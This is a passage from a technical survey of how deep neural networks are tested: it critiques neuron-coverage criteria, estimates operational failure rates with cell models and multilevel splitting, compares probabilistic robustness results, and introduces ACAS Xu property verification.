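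$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some }x\in T\}\big|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. One input activates four of them at a threshold of 0, which makes the coverage 67%, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, which makes it 17%. The choice matters just as much in a real network. A hundred CIFAR-10 photographs covered 95% of the neurons in a 56-layer network at a threshold of 0, and 1.3% at 0.75.

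Neuron coverage is also coarse, since a single high output is enough to cover a neuron for good. Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria in DeepGauge (2018), among them *k-multisection neuron coverage*. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\text{number of sections reached}}{k\,|N|}.$$

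If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 8 in training and $k=4$, three tests with outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the range's four sections. A test with an output of 9 falls outside the range and reaches none. DeepGauge counts such cases separately, as *neuron boundary coverage*.

In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed *surprise adequacy*, which gives each input a higher score the less it resembles the training data. The tester records the outputs of chosen neurons on the input and compares them with the same neurons' outputs on the training data. One version estimates how densely the training outputs lie around the new ones, and another measures the Euclidean distance between them. The score has no upper limit, so to measure coverage the tester sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the interval between them into buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain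 at least one test input's score.

### Adversarial examples become the bugs

Anyone who proposes a coverage criterion has to show that it is related to errors. This is difficult for neural networks because nobody has assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults to test against. Researchers used adversarial attacks as a substitute because attacks can produce any number of failures for almost any network, and each altered image keeps the label of the original.

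Ma and colleagues ran standard attacks, added the resulting images to the ordinary test set, and found that coverage rose on most of their criteria. Most later studies also judged coverage, a measure from software testing, by how it responded to attacks. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that studies of coverage have relied mainly on adversarial examples and have hardly examined other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong.

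The evidence from DeepGauge is weaker than it looks, because adding inputs to a test set can never lower neuron coverage, and adding almost any new kind of input is likely to raise it. To show that coverage responds to errors, an experimenter has to compare the increase from attacked images with the increase from an equal number of new images that the network classifies correctly.

Guided searches did find failures, but these too are hard to credit to coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier short paper by Li and colleagues, also from 2019, found adversarial examples spread throughout the space that the criteria divide into regions. If so, an attack that moves into a new region will find failures there, but it would have found them in the old regions as well.

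### Coverage against robustness and defects

Dong and colleagues tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the successful adversarial images from a different attack, for a total of 100 networks. Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an input that could change the prediction. The work took more than 6,100 hours of processor time.

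Dong and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness scores, ranging from −0.16 to −0.29. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time, so a value of −0.29 means that in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust. Only one of the other criteria correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was low and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

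In this comparison, all the networks for a dataset received the same test images, so differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the thoroughness of the tests. The retraining experiment is more relevant to a tester who wants to know whether adding coverage improves robustness. For each network, Dong and colleagues compared the coverage added by the adversarial images with the change in robustness after retraining. More added coverage was not associated with a larger gain in robustness under any of the criteria.

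Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests and kept the network fixed. They took two attacks, PGD and one by Carlini and Wagner, and added a term that penalises uneven activity within a layer, which pushes inactive neurons to become active. By changing the weight of this term they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties that a tester might want:

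| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (the attack's success rate) | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

To measure naturalness they used two standard scores from research on image generators, both of which rely on a network trained on ordinary photographs.

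As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Part of this drop results from the design, since an attack that must also even out neuron activity is less free to optimize for errors. But testers who use coverage to guide a search face the same trade-off. In DeepXplore, for example, the neuron term reduced the number of disagreements found.

The paper's summary states that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", which is stronger than the results support. Most of the correlations with defects were weak, and they varied between networks. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 for a digit network with ten hidden layers and −0.23 for a similar one with five. These results are better evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to defects than that it is a harmful one. The finding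 about naturalness is more consistent and should worry a safety tester more, because a failure on an image that no camera would record is of little use. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of a search.

### A continuous measure that can fall

Yuan and colleagues replied to the criticism in 2023 with a better measure. They listed eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Among other things, it should use the neurons' continuous outputs without thresholds, take account of correlations between neurons, and leave the tester no settings to choose. By their analysis no existing criterion met all eight, and their own, *Neural Coverage* or NLC, did. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons it is

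$$\mathrm{NLC}_l=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big|\mathrm{cov}(o_i,o_j)\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(o_i,o_j)$ is the covariance of the outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$ over the test set. For $i=j$ this is the variance, which measures how widely one neuron's outputs spread. The coverage of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Kim and colleagues object that this is not a coverage measure at all, and a single neuron is enough to show why. Two tests give it outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is

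$$\frac{10^2+(-10)^2}{2}=100.$$

The tester now adds two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance is

$$\frac{100+100+25+25}{4}=62.5.$$

The larger set contains every test in the smaller one and may reveal more errors, but its score is more than a third lower. This cannot happen with code coverage, because code run by an earlier test still counts as covered after a new test is added.

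Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem, so they updated the value only when a new test raised it and ignored the test otherwise. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester starts with +10 and −10, the value reaches 100, and +5 and −5 are ignored. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, the value is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

To measure the effect of test order, Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest values. On CIFAR-10, the lowest was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. If the values for two test sets differ by less than this, a tester cannot tell whether the difference comes from the tests or their order.

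NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell what share of the testing is done or when to stop. Its sum over layers mostly reflects the last layer, which contributed more than 89% of the total in every case that Kim and colleagues examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. A practical drawback, which they do not discuss, is that the determinant is zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or contains a neuron whose output never changes. They acknowledge that the determinant would not solve the problems of order and falling values.

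Kim and Yoo had a rival criterion, surprise adequacy, but their objection is arithmetical and holds regardless of who raises it. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide test generation or help researchers compare test sets, provided that someone deals with the falling values.

Kim and colleagues' criticism of the evidence for NLC is less conclusive. Yuan and colleagues had altered 1,000 test images with an attack, keeping only changes that left the prediction the same. They argued that this set should score below the full set of 10,000 ordinary images, since it was smaller and revealed no errors. Only NLC ranked the two sets in that order, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria respond to the alteration and not to errors. Kim and colleagues reply that such images lie closer to the network's decision boundaries and can be useful tests. To show this, they made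 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks by introducing mistakes that developers typically make. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions and the altered images exposed 46, a small difference. The comparison also may not test the claim about the smaller set, because Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered a tenth of it.

### Typing errors and attacks on language models

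Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Ma, who had led the work on DeepGauge, was a co-author. The models included BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which are old and small by 2026 standards, and most of the tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable.

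The study includes the control that the early work lacked. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and created two altered copies of the set. In one, they made small changes that left the prediction the same, such as "Htow" for "How". In the other, they used attacks to find small changes that made the prediction wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then added each copy to the original texts and compared the increases in coverage.

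Both copies raised coverage, in some cases by a lot. Adding the harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the attacks raised it by almost the same amount. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. The paper also gives this figure as 0.28%, and the rounded entries in its table average about 0.23 percentage points, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The extra increase was statistically significant for several criteria, so the criteria do respond to errors, but they respond far more to a text being new.

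The criteria were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them, one of equal size and one several times larger. They expected the original texts to score highest and the equal-sized set of near-copies to score lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model, compared with the five or six expected by chance. In a second experiment, they compared a set of texts from one class, a set twice as large from the same class, and a set of that larger size from two classes. Coverage rose in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases.

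The second result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because most of these criteria cannot fall when the tester doubles a set by adding texts to it. Only the step from one class to two is a real test. The first result uses a ranking that Ren and colleagues took from Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues dispute that ranking. When they picked 100 CIFAR-10 images from different clusters and filled the set with noisy copies, the network's activations were distributed almost as they were for the full test set. Choosing the 100 images at random worked about as well, and only sets built from a single cluster were clearly less varied. However, this measure compares average activations, and a person would still call 100 images repeated with noise less varied than 10,000 different ones.

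Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. A program altered 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and kept a new text for further changes if it raised coverage. They counted the adversarial examples among 10,000 generated texts:

| Guidance | Adversarial examples in 10,000 | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
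| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (new highs only) | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from guidance is 4.56% in the paper's abstract but 3.35% in its introduction. The results support the abstract's figure, as the difference in percentage points between 20.45% and 15.89%, which amounts to over a quarter more examples. This gain requires all three criteria together. Neuron coverage alone added 15 examples, and two unguided runs could easily differ by more than that.

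### Were adversarial examples the right yardstick?

The critics mostly judged the criteria by adversarial attacks, as the criteria's supporters had. Dong and colleagues measured robustness to small worst-case changes, Harel-Canada and colleagues counted successful attacks as defects, and Ren and colleagues used attacks to make their erroneous texts. Their studies give good reason to doubt that coverage helps against an attacker, but they provide much less evidence about the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs.

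Coverage is poorly suited to testing against attackers, because PGD follows the gradient straight to an error, and neither counting neurons nor varying the tests makes it stronger. The number of adversarial examples found is also a poor measure of success for a tester who cares about ordinary use. An undefended image classifier has an adversarial example close to almost every input, so finding more of them does little to show which road scenes or patients the network will get wrong.

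Kim and colleagues make a related point about ordinary software testing, where a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less of a program than a large set of routine tests that all pass. High coverage therefore does not imply success at finding faults. A good test set needs routine and borderline inputs as well as attacks. Kim and colleagues propose judging coverage criteria by real faults or, until someone collects enough of those, by deliberately introduced ones. This seems a better measure for safety, though deliberately introduced faults may differ from the ones developers overlook.

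One could also ask what testers need the inputs for. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label when testers have many unlabelled inputs but can label only a few. It tests how well each method helps to find faults, estimate the network's accuracy on the whole collection, and improve the network by retraining. The 1,640 experimental scenarios cover images, texts and Android apps, and include adversarial examples, corrupted inputs, data from a later period, naturally different data and changes in how common each class is.

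The goals of finding faults and estimating accuracy conflict. Suppose a network is right on 95% of 10,000 photographs, and a tester can label 100. If the tester picks those on which the network is least certain, perhaps 40 will turn out to be errors. That helps someone looking for faults, but it would put the network's accuracy at 60%. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors and give roughly the right accuracy, but it would offer little help to anyone who wants to repair the network.

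Zhang and colleagues count errors, but they also group similar errors into clusters and treat each cluster as one fault. This keeps them from counting one weakness many times, which DeepTest did with Rambo's errors in fog.

Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating accuracy with methods that choose varied inputs, which beat the methods designed for that purpose. The recommended methods include neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, but also two measures that compare features extracted by a separate network instead of using the tested network's neurons, so the recommendation does not establish that neuron coverage itself works well. The result is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that coverage responds much more to variety than to errors. Coverage criteria may therefore be most promising for choosing which inputs people should label, which does not require attacking the network.

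## Estimating how often a network fails

Software engineers argued about whether to look for faults or measure reliability long before neural networks. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of testing. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for as many faults as possible so that developers can remove them. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs from the operational profile, so failures appear as often as users would meet them. Only operational testing gives a sound basis for estimating how often the program will fail in use.

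Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by how reliable the program is after developers have corrected every failure found, whereas most earlier studies had rated methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. Suppose a program has one large fault that affects one use in 10,000, and a hundred small ones that each affect one use in 100 million. A debug tester who finds all the small faults and misses the large one lowers the failure rate by about 1%. An operational tester who runs 30,000 tests will probably find none of the small faults, but has a 95% chance of triggering the large one, which causes 99% of the failures.

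Debug testing can also be the better method. If the tester rightly suspects that the large fault affects only a kind of input that makes up 1% of use, 300 tests of that kind have the same 95% chance of triggering it. Frankl and colleagues found special cases that favour each method, but no general rule for which is better. The tester needs good guesses about where the faults are for debug testing and an accurate operational profile for operational testing.

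They use the term "failure region" for the set of failing inputs that a correction removes. They avoid "fault" because two programmers may correct the same failure in different ways. "Failure region" also suits neural networks, whose failures can't be traced to a single line of code. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao et al., 2019) compares the search for adversarial examples to debug testing. It adds that a single failing input matters less for a network than for ordinary software, since developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong.

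### A failure rate built from cells

An attack tests the neighbourhood of one input, and the operational profile describes how often inputs from that neighbourhood occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two kinds of information. They divide the space of inputs into small cells. If $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, the probability of an error on the next input is

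$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Here is an example with three cells:

| Cell | Probability in use | Failing share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0038 |

The network fails on 38 inputs in 10,000, and 20 of those failures come from cell C, which contains only 1% of inputs. A strong attack would find a failure in all three cells, so the developer could not use it to rank them and would not learn that repairing C more than halves the failure rate, while repairing A lowers it by less than a quarter.

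Counting failures without the profile doesn't solve this. A tester who ran a thousand random tests in each cell would find about 1, 10 and 200 failures, and would rank C first. The counts would be the same if only one input in a million fell in C, but repairing C would then hardly change the overall failure rate. If some errors are more dangerous than others, the tester can calculate a separate sum for the serious ones, such as red traffic lights that the network labels green.

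To estimate the profile, Zhao and colleagues place a smooth bump on every recorded input and add the bumps, so the estimate is high where inputs are concentrated. This step needs no labels. To estimate the failing share, they test random inputs inside each cell, which requires a correct label for the whole cell. They rely on an earlier finding that images of different classes in common collections are always separated by a minimum distance, and that half this distance is three to seven times the usual perturbation budget. One labelled image can therefore provide the label for a sufficiently small cell. If a cell contains no labelled image, they use the label the network gives to most random inputs in the cell.

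That last rule is a serious weakness. If the network is wrong throughout a cell, the vote counts its wrong answer as correct, so the estimated share of failing inputs there is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that people label inputs from such regions once there is a way to detect them.

The rule may have affected even their simplest example, in which a network classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but the cell model put its failure rate at 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper bound that is almost the same. The method assumes the data come from the operational profile, so the test error estimates the same rate and the two figures should roughly agree. Zhao and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network is robust, but the votes in cells without data could also explain it. The upper bound also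 looks too low, because their formula gives about 0.88% with the variance they report.

Images need far too many cells for this method. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph into just two halves produces about $10^{925}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used variational autoencoders to compress each image into a latent vector of 8 or 16 numbers. They divided the space of these vectors into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for handwritten digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10.

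| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Failing share, all tested cells equal | Failing share, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The digit network is much more reliable on common shapes than on rare ones, so weighting by how often each shape occurs in use lowers its estimated failure rate by about two thirds. The weights make little difference for CIFAR-10. Both estimates are higher than the test error because they include failures on randomly changed versions of each image.

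The estimate must also include the untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of use and assuming that the network fails on every input in the rest. This is cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, so the estimate can't show that the network fails less than once in 10,000 inputs.

### Operational adversarial examples

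Zhao and colleagues use the term *operational adversarial examples* for failures that users are relatively likely to encounter. Not every natural-looking image qualifies. For example, a failure on a realistic photograph of a camel on a motorway hardly matters for a car sold only in Norway.

Drawing tests from the profile finds few failures, so they propose to combine it with the attacker's gradient:

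1. The tester estimates the operational profile and builds a collection of inputs that represents it.
2. From this collection, the tester picks starting inputs that are common in use and lie where the network seems likely to fail.
3. Around each starting input, the tester uses the gradient to search for failures, allowing only changes that look natural.
4. The developer retrains the network on the failures.
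5. The tester estimates the new failure rate and returns to step 2 if it is still too high.

Natural appearance stands in for the profile in step 3, because nobody can estimate the probability of each individual image.

The proposal is a research plan without experiments. Its second step needs both conditions, as the three cells show. A tester who searched only where most inputs fall would spend nearly all the effort on cell A, which causes fewer than half as many failures as C. A cell's priority should depend on the product of its probability and its failing share. Retraining changes the network's answers everywhere, so in step 5 the tester has to measure all the cells again, including those that had no failures before.

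### How many tests a low failure rate takes

A tester who can draw inputs from the profile doesn't need cells to estimate the overall failure rate. If the network fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in 10,000, the tester needs a run so long that a network with exactly that rate would survive it at most 5% of the time:

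$$(1-0.0001)^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}956 .$$

About 30,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate, so a limit of one failure in a billion needs three billion tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, say that inferring reliability from successful tests is especially difficult in the area of "ultra-high dependability".

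These numbers apply only if no test fails. After a single failure, the tester needs about 47,400 tests in total for the same claim. A network whose true rate is half the limit, one in 20,000, would pass all 30,000 tests only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for planning a test that can distinguish two such rates. With a 5% risk of error in either direction, telling one in 20,000 from one in 10,000 takes about 315,000 tests.

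The tests also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they don't count as separate tests. If the developer retrains the network, the tester has to start again, because the bound applies only to the version that passed.

Every test needs a correct label too, which can cost more than running the network. Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to know how well a network it bought reads its own patients' scans. The hospital can collect scans easily, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may take a biopsy.

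Grouping the inputs reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a network is highly confident about 90% of images and right on 99% of those, but right on only half of the others. A tester who takes exactly 90% of the sample from the first group and 10% from the second needs about 61 labels for every 100 that a simple random sample would need for the same precision, because the proportions no longer vary by chance.

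Grouping by confidence works poorly when the network doesn't suit its new surroundings, which is what the hospital is worried about. Li and colleagues instead use the outputs of the last hidden layer. Their algorithm picks a small sample in which these outputs are distributed much as they are in the whole collection. In their experiments, it needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. Halving the labels would help the hospital a lot, but it would not help anyone who needs to show a failure rate of one in a billion, because 1.5 billion tests are still too many to run.

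### Multilevel splitting

Labels are easier to obtain within a small neighbourhood of a labelled image, because every input there has the same correct class. The remaining obstacle is computing time, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) greatly reduce in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They use *multilevel splitting*, a technique from 1951 that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

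The method needs a measure $s(x)$ of how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues define $s(x)$ as the highest score among the incorrect classes minus the score of the correct class. The network fails when $s(x)\ge0$.

1. The tester draws 10,000 random inputs from the chosen distribution, such as all changes within a perturbation budget, and sorts them by $s$.
2. The score that the top tenth reach becomes the first level, $L_1$. The tester discards the other inputs and copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
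3. Each copy takes many small random steps. The tester rejects any step that would take it below the level or outside the budget, so the copies spread out over the region above $L_1$.
4. The tester sets a higher level in the same way and repeats the process until the level reaches zero.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that reached each level:

$$P(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big),\qquad L_0=-\infty,\quad L_K=0.$$

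If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the inputs, and 30% of the inputs in the ninth make the network fail, the estimate is $0.1^8\times0.3=3\times10^{-9}$. With 1,000 steps per copy, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 33 billion runs to estimate the same probability to within roughly 10%. For the linear classifier in Gaussian noise, which fails with probability about $10^{-23}$, two dozen rounds would be enough.

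If the network cannot fail, the level never reaches zero. The tester therefore chooses a minimum probability in advance, stops when the product falls below it, and reports zero. A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the method has found at least one, but an estimate of zero does not rule them out.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties for the network, and formal verification showed that 172 of them had counterexamples and 328 did not. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property found no counterexamples for 8 of the 172. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

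The method also worked on a network with about two million weights, where each estimate for a single photograph took 5 to 15 minutes. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, because it works poorly with many inputs. They suggest using gradients, the attacker's main tool, to guide the random steps.

Multilevel splitting works well only if the score tends to rise near failures. If a small pocket of failures is surrounded by inputs that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin, the copies may climb towards other inputs and miss the pocket. The result also covers only one neighbourhood, so the tester still needs the profile to combine many such results into a failure rate for the whole system.

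### Probabilistic robustness and PRBench

If $\delta$ is a random change drawn from a stated distribution, the *probabilistic robustness* of a network at an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

An attack searches for a permitted change that causes an error, while probabilistic robustness is the share of permitted changes that do not cause one. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on both measures, using 229 models, 7 datasets and 10 network designs. The methods included several forms of adversarial training and others aimed directly at probabilistic robustness, such as training on images with random noise.

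The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise changes each value by a random amount up to the stated limit. A limit of 0.03 is close to the usual attack budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
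| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training and 3 for training with noise.

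Adversarial training usually did best on both adversarial and probabilistic robustness across the benchmark. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness generally kept more of the ordinary accuracy and had a smaller performance gap between training and test images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, since adversarial training improves it as a side effect.

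However, their averages for probabilistic robustness include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. A user also suffers from the others. Multiplying the average by the ordinary accuracy gives the approximate share of all noisy test images that the network gets right, leaving out the few errors that noise happens to correct:

| Noise up to | Trained with uniform noise | Adversarially trained (PGD) |
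|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.12 | 66.4% | 79.5% |

By this measure, the network trained with noise makes less than half as many errors at 0.03 as the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network is better only when the noise is much stronger than the attack budget. A developer who expects mild noise and no attackers would therefore have good reason to train with noise.

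The generalisation figures support counting all images. Zhang and colleagues report that probabilistic robustness at 0.03 was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images for the PGD network, and 4.83 points higher for the network trained with noise. The PGD network's test average was already 99.63%, so its training average could be at most 0.37 points higher. The 11.4-point gap must therefore come from a different average, presumably one that treats misclassified images as failures.

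### When the profile is unknown or changes

The strongest practical objection to these estimates is that engineers often don't know the operational profile. Wiesbrock shows how much this can matter with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would report 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs would report 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about three dogs to four cats, the correct figure is 90.7%.

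Either tester could have reached this figure without new photographs by weighting the two groups correctly. But weighting does not make up for a shortage of data. With only 100 dogs, the weighted result has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a sample of 1,000 in the right proportions.

Wiesbrock proposes writing the operational design domain as a probability distribution. The engineer starts with an *ontology*, a formal list of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. For an automatic train, the properties might include the type of line, the curvature of the track, the distance to a signal and the weather. The engineer then states how often each value occurs and how the properties depend on each other, for example that rain makes pedestrians less common. An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of each combination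 of values. The tester can draw combinations at random and stage or simulate them.

The engineer should keep subdividing these combinations until the network is likely to fail equally often throughout each one. The combinations then serve the same purpose as the cells of Zhao and colleagues, but people can read and dispute them, and can set a required failure rate for each. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which could meet the overall requirement even though dark-skinned people face 200 times the risk that light-skinned people do.

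Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly subdivide a real domain systematically, but considers any approximation of the population better than none. That view is too generous, because the tester with 900 cats also had an approximation. A rough profile is useful if the tester also reports how the result changes when the profile's weights change.

With the cell model, a tester can recalculate the failure rate for a new mix of inputs without running new tests, as long as the failing share within each cell stays the same. For example, if the share of inputs in cell C rises from 1% to 5% and the share in A falls to match, the failure rate roughly triples, from 0.0038 to about 0.0118. A tester with only a single run of 30,000 successful tests can't make this correction unless they recorded which cell each input came from.

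Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile from past records, simulations and expert knowledge, then updating it from unlabelled inputs while the system is running. A separate program can watch for sudden changes. These methods can detect that fog has become more common, but they cannot show what share of inputs the network fails on in a kind of fog that nobody has tested.

An attacker ignores the profile and can keep sending one input that fails. An attacker who can choose only the cell, not the exact input, can still raise the failure rate in the three-cell example from 0.0038 to 0.2 by always choosing C. If one input in 250 came from an attacker who can choose the exact input, attacks would cause more failures than chance does.

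Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, for whom the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the number of failures. An attacker could find a failing input even if such inputs are so rare that the method's estimate is zero, or if their total probability is exactly zero, which is possible in a continuous input space.

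## Proving a property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Only a proof can rule out failures that rare. Much of the research on such proofs concerns ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for a large number of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers explored replacing the table with neural networks. In an early prototype, 45 small networks approximated the table in less than 3 megabytes.

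### Five numbers in, five scores out

Each network receives five numbers that describe an encounter between the aircraft it advises and another aircraft, the intruder:

- $\rho$, the distance between them in feet
- $\theta$, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the two speeds in feet per second

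Each network returns five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine.

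Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum $z$ and applies the function $\max(0,z)$, called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot show that a network behaves well between the tested situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict". As inequalities, it requires that whenever

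$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960,$$

at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict". An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of at least 3.10 puts the intruder within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, which here means that the network gives the same advice as long as no input differs by more than a set amount from its value in one chosen encounter.

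Property 3 specifies which advice is unacceptable across a whole region of flight situations. The robustness query checks only that the advice stays the same for situations close to one encounter, so a network that gives the same wrong advice in all of them still passes. An engineer can write a robustness query without knowing anything about flying, but property 3 requires somebody to decide what the aircraft should do.

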